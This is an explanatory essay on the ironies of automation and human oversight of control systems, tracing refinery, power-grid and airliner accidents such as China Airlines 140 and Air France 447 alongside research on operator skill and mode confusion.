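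She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control, so the equipment should report unusual corrections. Where operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She rejected the idea of keeping operators alert with artificial computer failures, because they would stop trusting the computer.

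She found mixed evidence on computer assistance. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. She also wondered whether a display could be so clear that operators took in the information without thinking about it and learned little about the plant. She wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

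Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered experiments and did not try to measure how often each problem caused accidents. Some of her remedies also conflict with each other. Practicing manual control on a live plant means running it less well for part of each day, which few managers would welcome.

Hollnagel and Dekker have since extended the ironies to procedures. Companies write procedures to make work uniform, but departing from them can be safer in unusual situations. Three Mile Island complicates this, because the crew were following a rule about the pressurizer, not improvising, when they overrode a correct automatic response. Freedom to depart from procedures would have helped them only if they had also known what was happening.

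### Too many alarms, and none

Bainbridge wanted alarms for anything that people must notice quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Lightning upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994, and the crew spent hours trying to steady it. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel that should have been draining. Early that afternoon about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

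In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. British guidance published five years later advised designers to aim for no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times that. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also faults the screens, which gave no overview of the process, and the decision to keep the unit running instead of shutting it down. With an overview, the operators might have compared what was entering the vessel with what was leaving it, which no one could have worked out from alarms arriving that fast.

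The opposite failure occurred in Ohio on 14 August 2003, when the alarm software in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, which operators could have checked by hand if they had known of the fault. Nobody in the control room knew, because the system had no alarm to warn them that the alarm software had stopped working.

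At 2:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly switched itself off. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it and dismissed the report. At 2:41 the computer running the alarm software failed. A backup computer took over, but the alarm program remained stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

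The computers automatically messaged the company's technicians, who restarted the main machine by 3:08 and saw all its programs running. They did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again, and the alarms were still frozen.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 3:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the technicians about the problem. They discussed restarting the whole system, but the operators feared losing the information they still had. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread beyond Ohio, and 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

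An alarm to warn operators that the alarm system had failed would have cost very little and might have given them more than an hour to act. Still, NERC, the organisation that set reliability rules for the grid, attributed the blackout to what people and organisations had decided, done or failed to do, such as not keeping trees clear of the lines. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), declined to call the software failure a cause. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, though not in this way, and the company had already decided to replace the system.

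### Can an organisation prevent such accidents?

NERC called the causes of the blackout preventable. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for Kemeny's commission, doubted that all such accidents could be prevented. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

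Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see, as when a leak at the top of a tank makes its water level rise. It is tightly coupled when one event leads quickly to the next, with little chance to stop the sequence. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs prompt, centrally planned responses. Perrow thought that nuclear plants needed both and that no organisation could do both. Adding safety devices might not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

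Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, a power company and aircraft carrier crews. They found that authority on a carrier follows rank in quiet periods but moves to whoever has the relevant skill when flying gets busy, and that even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Perrow had thought this combination impossible. The crews also trained constantly and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. The researchers called organisations like these high-reliability organisations.

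Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability view to do well, since no weapon had gone off by accident, but he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a radar station reported a missile launched from Cuba because a test tape was running as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. La Porte and Rochlin answered that they had never claimed accidents could not happen, only that some organisations were far better than others at avoiding them.

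Perrow's theory is difficult to refute, because its defenders can attribute any long safe record to luck. But Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for it than he supposed. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 2001 that the accident was an ordinary management failure, since the fault had already appeared at Davis-Besse and Dunn had written down the remedy. Perrow could reply that a company receives many warnings and learns only afterwards which one mattered. That explains why busy people leave a memo unanswered, but it doesn't show that the accident was inevitable. His point about safety devices has better support. In Ohio, the backup computer meant to keep the alarms running loaded the same stalled program and failed too.

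### Control rooms in 2025 and 2026

Some failures now develop too fast for control-room operators to stop. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than 30 seconds after the first large losses of generation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that operators had spent the previous half hour damping unusual oscillations, and that their measures had raised the voltage as a side effect. Excess voltage then tripped one generator after another. FirstEnergy's operators, if informed, might have saved the grid by cutting off some customers in time, but once the collapse began in Spain, only automatic protection could have acted fast enough, as Bainbridge had said of failures that develop within seconds.

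Most American reactors still have control rooms based on the panels of the 1970s and 1980s, with screens added since. Designers of small reactors want to run them with far fewer people. American regulators have accepted NuScale's plan for a crew of three to run up to 12 small reactors from one room, and in May 2025 they approved the company's newer six-reactor design. After a shutdown, the reactors are meant to cool themselves without any action by the crew. Operators would then not have to take over urgently, as they did with bad results in 1979, but they would still have to understand a plant in which they almost never had to intervene.

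Refineries and chemical plants have gone further in letting software make routine decisions. In 2025 the control-system maker Honeywell reported that an AI assistant at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was predicting trouble an average of 12 minutes ahead and leaving operators to decide what to do. In Japan, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learning program control the valves of a distillation column for 35 days in 2022, and the plant adopted it permanently the next year. Operators had previously adjusted those valves by hand because conventional automation could not manage the column, and doing so had given them the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended.

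## China Airlines 140, 1994: a crew working against its autopilot

Pilots choose what an airliner's autopilot does by selecting modes. In altitude-hold mode it keeps the aircraft at one height. In land mode it follows a radio beam down to the runway, and in go-around mode it abandons the landing and climbs away. Some modes change automatically when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active.

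Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which operating state a machine is in. A clear display did not prevent the crash of China Airlines Flight 140. The annunciator was correct, unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, and the captain read it aloud, but his first officer still pushed against the autopilot for half a minute. The aircraft crashed less than a minute after the first officer switched the autopilot off.

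### One hundred seconds

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the flight from its recorders. On 26 April 1994, the Airbus A300 from Taipei was descending towards Nagoya in good visibility, with the first officer flying by hand. At 8:14:05 p.m., a little above 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered go-around mode. The go-around lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and a pilot's fingers move in the triggering direction when they grip the knob.

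The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward to return to the landing path. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them switched on both autopilots. It isn't clear from the voice recording who did it or why, though the commission thought the crew may have wanted the autopilots to bring the aircraft back to the path in land mode. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in that mode.

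Two surfaces on the A300's tail control its pitch. The control column moves the elevator, which is hinged to the back of a much larger surface, the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer tilts slowly to balance, or trim, the aircraft so that the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The first officer's push moved the elevator nose-down, while the autopilots, set to climb, tilted the stabilizer nose-up. In 18 seconds the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees to 12.3, close to its limit. It has about three times the area of the elevator, so the elevator soon could no longer counteract it.

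As the column grew heavier, the first officer pressed the trim switch three times, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on. The captain kept telling him to push, and twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Neither man managed to cancel the mode. The land-mode button alone could not do it, and they would have had to select another mode for climb or descent and another for steering.

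At 8:14:49 the first officer switched the autopilots off, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he said. Eight seconds later a system meant to prevent stalls applied full thrust because the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The captain took over and held the column fully forward, but the nose kept rising. He then gave up the landing and added thrust for a real go-around. The aircraft pitched up to 53 degrees, stalled at about 1,700 feet and hit the ground beside the runway, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

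The captain clearly knew the name of the active mode. According to the commission, he probably either did not realise that the autopilots were on or believed that the first officer could safely overpower them. He may have got that belief from the Boeing 747s he had flown, or from the A300 itself, which let pilots assist the autopilot with pressure on the controls while it was lining up with the landing beam.

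### Why the autopilot did not let go

In most modes, pushing on the column with more than 15 kilograms of force switched off the A300's autopilot. It did not in go-around mode or the last stage of an automatic landing, presumably because an accidental nudge that switched the autopilot off close to the ground could be dangerous. In those modes, a pilot who pushed hard enough could still overpower the autopilot, disconnecting its motor from the elevator until he let go. But the autopilot stayed connected to the stabilizer, so it and the pilot could move two parts of the tail in opposite directions.

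The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of the accident's lessons, says the design assumed that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long. The flight manual warned that doing so in these two modes could be hazardous, but it also presented the override as protection against a misbehaving autopilot, without explaining when to use it. The commission thought a pilot could read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting the override.

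An early version of the A300-600 had a warning that might have saved the flight. A sound called the "whooler" alerted the crew whenever the stabilizer kept moving, whether or not the autopilot was on. British regulators found that it sounded too often during automatic landings and asked Airbus to make it sound less often. Airbus removed it for all flight on autopilot. The remaining signs of stabilizer movement were two small indicators and a pair of turning wheels on the pedestal between the seats, which the pilots would have had to notice in a dark cockpit while also watching the runway.

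### Three earlier incidents and a recommended repair

Pilots had worked against their autopilots in this way at least three times before. In March 1985, the crew of an A300 pushed against the autopilot in altitude-hold mode, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. Airbus responded by making the autopilot disconnect under 15 kilograms of force, except in go-around mode. French regulators approved the change in 1988.

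In January 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers at 860 feet and pushed the control column forward to spare his passengers an abrupt climb. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew wound the stabilizer back by hand. Two years later, at Moscow, the crew of an Airbus A310 pushed the column forward against a go-around they had selected themselves. Their aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It stalled, dived and climbed again several times, reaching 11,755 feet on the fourth climb, while the crew believed the autopilot was still on.

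In a June 1993 bulletin, Airbus offered airlines a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", not "mandatory". China Airlines judged it not urgent and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it went for repair. This plan had some basis, since the airline had sent eight such computers for repair in 1992, but none needed repair in the ten months between the bulletin and the crash.

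The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of danger. It criticised Airbus for acting slowly and explaining the incidents poorly, and French regulators for not ordering the change sooner. Within about a week of the crash, Taiwan's authorities told China Airlines to make the modification, and the airline finished by September. France made it compulsory for all operators in August. The commission noted that even a modified aircraft remained exposed below 400 feet.

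The pilots' training had not filled the gap. The first officer's simulator course included a demonstration of misusing the autopilot in a go-around. An instructor had marked it complete, but investigators could not establish what the first officer had been shown. The captain had trained on a different simulator, which, according to French and Taiwanese officials, could not reproduce the override in go-around mode. The operators at Three Mile Island had also practised on a simulator that could not reproduce the fault they later faced.

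The Japanese commission's list of twelve causes includes the position of the lever, the missing warning, the unclear manual, the automatic burst of thrust and the modification that nobody had made compulsory. That list is hard to reconcile with the FAA's statement that the investigation focused primarily on crew error. The crew made serious mistakes, and the captain took over late. But the Helsinki captain had made nearly the same mistakes five years earlier, at a different airline, which suggests that the aircraft's design made them more likely.

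### What researchers had asked, and what pilots told them

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA had raised many of the relevant questions 14 years before the crash, in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). They wrote that engineers could now automate most cockpit functions and had to ask whether they should. They doubted that automation removed human error. In one of their examples, a propeller aircraft had a device that automatically shut down a failed engine after take-off, to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong one in haste. A broken hose made the device shut down a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other one, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

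Wiener and Curry set out a research programme covering control tasks, skills, monitoring, alarms and pilots' attitudes to their work. Their questions included whether a system should change its own configuration and then inform the crew or wait for approval, and whether it should explain the change. They also suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, because crews could come to trust it and it could still fail often enough to cause harm. Crews expect bad equipment to fail and stay practised at coping, and they rarely have to step in when equipment is excellent.

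Wiener and Curry also distinguished automating control from automating monitoring, which designers tended to treat as one. A computer can fly while a person monitors it, or a person can fly while a computer monitors them, and designers can automate either job to any degree. Fitts and his colleagues had preferred the second arrangement in 1951. Wiener and Curry did not favor either in general, but their first guideline, which the A300's trim system did not meet, was that operators should find a control system easy to interpret, so that they could tell when it was working improperly.

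Wiener then spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) found that they were enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided over whether automation reduced their workload and errors. When pilots rated their agreement with 36 statements, about 55% agreed that things still happened that surprised them. About one in five said there were still modes and features they did not understand, although many had flown the aircraft for more than a year. Wiener's short summary of the work in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* described the equipment as highly reliable. The surprises came mostly from machines working as designed.

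Later surveys got much the same answers. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1998), Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline. The 562 who returned usable forms had flown these aircraft for an average of 2,657 hours, and their views closely matched those of Wiener's less experienced pilots. An Australian survey of 1,268 airline pilots, which the Flight Safety Foundation published alongside Wiener's *Transition to Glass* (1999), found that about three in five were still being surprised.

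Hutchins and his colleagues also asked pilots whether they always consulted the mode annunciator. Several admitted that they did not, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Part of the difficulty is that the annunciator summarises complicated logic. The engineers' diagrams of it run to dozens of pages, and Hutchins and his colleagues doubted that even its creators could easily understand all of it.

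The same group noticed that pilots' survey answers may partly reflect the profession's common opinion. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes interviews with pilots about to train on the Airbus A320. Those who had never flown a highly automated aircraft voiced the same concerns as those who had, so pilots evidently learn from one another what to think about automation. The 1998 survey also had a response rate of only about 20%.

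Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, collected reports of "automation surprises" and observed crews learning to fly the Boeing 737-300. In 1994 they published an experiment in which 20 pilots of that aircraft each flew a simulated trip containing tasks designed to expose gaps in their knowledge. In one task, the pilots had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Most pulled the thrust levers back without switching off the automatic throttle, which at that speed could push the levers forward again. The pilots handled routine tasks well but had trouble in unusual situations, where they lost track of the active mode or did not know what it would do next.

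Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and heading far more than the annunciator, and often missed automatic mode changes. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) estimated that pilots missed 30 to 40% of the mode changes that the display marked with a temporary green box. They counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner.

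A better display could reduce missed mode changes, but it would have done little for the captain at Nagoya, who had noticed the change within seconds. He needed to know how to leave the mode, whether the autopilots were on, and what they were doing to the stabilizer.

### The 1996 review

In 1994 the FAA asked a team of its own specialists, European regulators and academics to examine how crews worked with automation in every modern type of airliner. In its 1996 report, the team considered design, training and regulation as well as "crew error". It found weaknesses in pilots' understanding of what their automation could do, and in their awareness of its modes and of the aircraft's path and speed. The FAA lists several problems with autopilots, including interactions that left aircraft badly out of trim, manoeuvres that pilots would not expect, and flight manuals with too little information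 about the autopilot's limits.

The team knew that airlines and manufacturers were reluctant to pay for safety changes without a strong link to an accident. The handling of the 1993 Airbus bulletin had shown this reluctance. The journalist David Learmount reported the team's warning that the weaknesses could lead to more accidents if nobody acted soon.

Some changes began before the investigation ended. In August 1994 the NTSB (1994), the American accident investigation agency, recommended regular training on the hazard, an autopilot that disconnected at any height and in any mode when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls, and an alert whenever the stabilizer moved. In November the FAA gave American operators 60 days to install Airbus's modification, which only partly met the second recommendation.

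Broader rules took longer. The FAA issued guidance in 1999 on assessing human factors when certifying new cockpits, and rewrote its autopilot rule in 2006. Under the rewritten rule, overpowering the autopilot must not create a hazard, and designers must minimise confusion about what the autopilot is doing. Another rule, proposed in 2011 and adopted in 2013, requires cockpit equipment that helps crews detect and manage their own errors.

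The FAA and the industry also changed how pilots learn to recover from a stall. Instructors used to stress adding thrust and losing as little height as possible. They now teach pilots to disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, push the nose down, and add thrust only as needed, a sequence that would have suited the A300 at Nagoya much better.

The rules' effect is hard to judge because they apply mainly to new designs, and airliners stay in service for decades. In 2013 another working group told the FAA that pilots still commonly had trouble selecting, noticing and understanding modes. A more recent survey of 145 airline pilots, which Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* attributes to the researcher Joris Field, found that they experienced mode confusion twice a year on average. At that rate, it would be rare on any one flight, but an airline with many pilots would still have many cases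 a year.

### Who should have the last word

The Nagoya crash intensified an old dispute about whether a pilot should always be able to overrule the computer. Boeing had traditionally held that the pilot should, if necessary by pushing harder on the controls. Airbus designed the A320, which entered service in 1988, to limit what the pilot can do. While its sensors and computers are working normally, the pilot cannot stall it or bank it beyond a set angle, however far they move the stick.

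The argument for the pilot is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Pilots interviewed for *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* made this point before they had flown an Airbus. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its sensor units began sending false readings. The flight computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed its nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It pitched down twice, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew.

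Overriding automation can also be dangerous if the automation stays on. In September 1993, the automatic system of an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around just before landing in Tahiti. The pilot continued the landing by holding back all four thrust levers by hand, which worked only as long as he kept hold of them. According to the FAA, one lever slipped from his grip during the landing and moved to full thrust. With one engine pushing forward and others in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway and ended up in a lagoon.

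Limits help most when a pilot has no time to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. When birds disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 over New York in January 2009, the captain glided down to the Hudson River, and everyone survived. American investigators found that the computer's limits had let him hold the stick fully back before touchdown without risking a stall, though the same software kept him from raising the nose quite as far as he was asking. At Nagoya, by contrast, the automatic burst of thrust meant to prevent a stall helped cause one, because its designers had not allowed for a stabilizer so far out of position.

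The A300 followed neither rule consistently. It gave the pilot control of the elevator but left the stabilizer to the autopilot, which was worse than giving either of them control of both. There is a strong case for an autopilot to yield completely, because the crew can do its job themselves. Hard limits are more difficult to judge, since they can save an aircraft when their data are right and endanger it when the data are wrong. But yielding is also risky, because an autopilot that disconnects returns the aircraft to its pilots immediately, whether or not they are ready, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. Pilots also need to know that automation is there to overrule it properly, and Boeing did not ensure this when it added a new automatic trim function to the 737 MAX.

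## Air France 447, 2009: an autopilot that handed back control

An autopilot disconnects when it stops getting reliable measurements. The pilots must then fly by hand, often in the same weather that disrupted the sensors. This happened on 1 June 2009 to an Air France Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at night and in cloud, 35,000 feet above the Atlantic. Its displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute. By the time all of them were correct again, the aircraft was stalling, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage and the flight recorders, 3,900 metres down.

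### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2 a.m. GMT. A 32-year-old copilot with 2,936 flying hours was at the controls in the right-hand seat. The other copilot, aged 37, had more than twice as many hours. The captain had implied that the younger man would stand in for him, but never said so with both copilots present.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which the pressure rises as the aircraft flies faster. That night ice crystals probably built up in the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. The pressure in the tubes dropped, and so did the displayed speed.

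The A330's flight computers compare three speed measurements and normally use the middle one. If the measurements disagree too much, or the accepted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to a simpler set of control rules called alternate law. The pilot then has only a stall warning, without the stall protection provided by the full set of rules, normal law.

The times below come from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators.

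| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The younger copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 | The older copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues. The younger copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling back. |
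| About 61 | All the displayed speeds are correct and agree, at 185 knots. |
| 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 132 | The younger copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. In cruise, the A330 was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. When the copilot pulled back on the stick, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, to about 38,000 feet. An aircraft that climbs 3,000 feet from cruising speed loses about 80 knots of true airspeed even if its engines exactly balance the drag, and a slower wing needs a steeper angle to hold the aircraft up. As he kept pulling,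 the stabilizer on the tail moved automatically from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 and stayed there.

The stall warning then became misleading. Angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable in a weak airflow, so to prevent false alarms the computers ignored them whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The falling aircraft was at such an extreme angle that its measured speeds dropped below that limit, and the warning stopped although the stall was worse than ever. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned, but the on-and-off warning made it harder for him to work out what was wrong.

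### What the pilots could see

A loud alert signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message gave the reason. The computers had detected inconsistent speed readings, yet the cockpit's message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

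The older copilot read these messages aloud while the aircraft climbed. He could not easily see how his colleague was moving the stick, because each pilot on an A330 has his own small stick at his side. No instrument showed the angle of attack. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude sounded during 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning.

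The flight director, which displays a pair of green bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, added to the confusion. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back automatically in a different mode, directing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. Following the bars would have kept the nose too high.

The pilots still had working displays of pitch and altitude, apart from a brief altitude error of about 300 feet. The older copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The younger man lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The BEA noted that the aircraft would have stayed practically level in pitch without any input from him.

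The investigators found the first pull fairly easy to understand. The copilot was startled, the aircraft had rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds, and his display briefly showed it losing height. They could not explain why he kept pulling. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said so, reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which was true only in normal law. None of the three men ever mentioned the stall warning, a synthetic voice that kept repeating the word "stall".

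### Training for a different emergency

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise the speeds disagreed but no failure messages appeared. On Flight 447 many messages appeared, and neither copilot connected them with the procedure he had practised. The pilots had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and had known the stall was coming. They had no training in flying by hand at cruising height, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

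Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before. According to the BEA, they never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft still stayed close to their intended paths, so Airbus, Air France and the regulators thought that having a procedure kept the risk under control, even though crews were not using it. They concentrated on replacing the probes, and Air France received its first batch of a newer type less than a week before the crash.

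### Does watching make people worse at taking over?

The crash cannot show whether pilots who flew by hand more often would have coped better. Psychologists had studied similar questions in laboratories for years, usually by giving people an automated task and then making the automation fail.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had students make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that could advise them or decide for them. Automation ranged from none to full. When the system failed, students who had relied on more automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching. Students doing a simple task are very different from an airline crew, but the experiment separated the out-of-the-loop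 problem from the gradual loss of skill, because none of the students had years of practice to lose.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in NASA's Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

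The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with full automation and 15% of the time without the autopilot or flight director, a difference that could be due to chance. They did much worse when navigating without the flight management computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one made no errors. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found a similar pattern in 1971 among new pilots who had not flown for four months. Bainbridge had predicted the loss of both handling and thinking skills, and so far the evidence is stronger for the loss of thinking skills.

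Casner and colleagues then blocked the speed sensors, so that every airspeed display was wrong. They had switched off the automatic fault warnings and told the copilot not to help with the diagnosis. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 15 followed the false speed until they set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column before a stall. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the rest between four and 13 times. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust.

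During the session, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also set off the stick shaker more often. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but with 16 pilots the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It also doesn't show that daydreaming had worn away their skill, because pilots who were already weaker at diagnosing faults might also follow a flight less closely.

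Pilots who said they sometimes practised with confusing instrument readings did no better in these tests than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. That explanation would also fit what happened on Air France 447.

### Eighteen experiments and a dispute

A 2014 analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others measured the trade-off between routine performance and recovery after a failure. For each of 18 experiments, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a better result, and −1 means that it always went with a worse one.

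| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The scores measure how consistent the pattern was across experiments, not how much slower or worse people became. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the scores for performance after takeover and awareness were both −0.84. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which Endsley and David Kaber published four years later, the awareness score was +0.60 and performance after takeover was almost unrelated to the amount of automation.

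The score for performance after takeover fell to −0.90 in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out the action. But only two of those six experiments measured performance after takeover, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. A drop at that point is plausible, but this is weak evidence for telling designers exactly where to stop automating.

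Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect on professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures with different amounts of computer help. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and by one measure it improved their awareness. In a separate reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

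Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered that the simulated failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the computer helping the operators kept working. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. This is a convincing objection to the experiment, since automation that keeps working should help operators. It does not fill the gap the critics had identified, and Wickens and colleagues conceded that their own analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work. The strength of the effect among professionals remains unknown.

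### How flying became safer

Even so, airline travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded an airliner between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, an improvement of almost 40 times. Newer designs also have lower fatal accident rates over their whole service, according to Airbus. The rate is about 0.7 per million flights for jets of the generation that began in the mid-1960s, about 0.2 for the next generation, which introduced electronic displays and flight management computers, and about 0.1 for aircraft with computer limits like those of the A330.

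Automation deserves only part of the credit. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, radar improved, and new equipment warned crews of high ground. But it would be unreasonable to conclude from these figures that airliners would be safer without autopilots.

The experiments concern something narrower, which is how people perform once the automation has stopped. An invented example shows how they can do worse at this while flying becomes safer. Suppose that hand-flown airliners have one fatal accident per million flights, and automation prevents nine-tenths of them. It also hands back control without warning on ten flights in every million, and crews who are out of practice crash on 1% of those. The new rate is

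0.1 + (10 × 0.01) = 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights.

Flying is now five times safer, but half of the remaining accidents follow a sudden handover. If better practice reduced the crews' failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, the accident total would fall to 0.12. The safety record justifies keeping the automation but not neglecting the pilots. Real handovers usually end well, as they did for the earlier crews who lost their speed readings.

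### Practising the surprise

Some changes to pilot training were under way before anyone found the recorders. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop had crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its captain pulled back against a stall warning, and in 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require better training. The resulting 2013 rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches, banks or changes speed far beyond normal. Pilots also had to practise flying by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. Many simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately, so the FAA set new standards for them in 2016.

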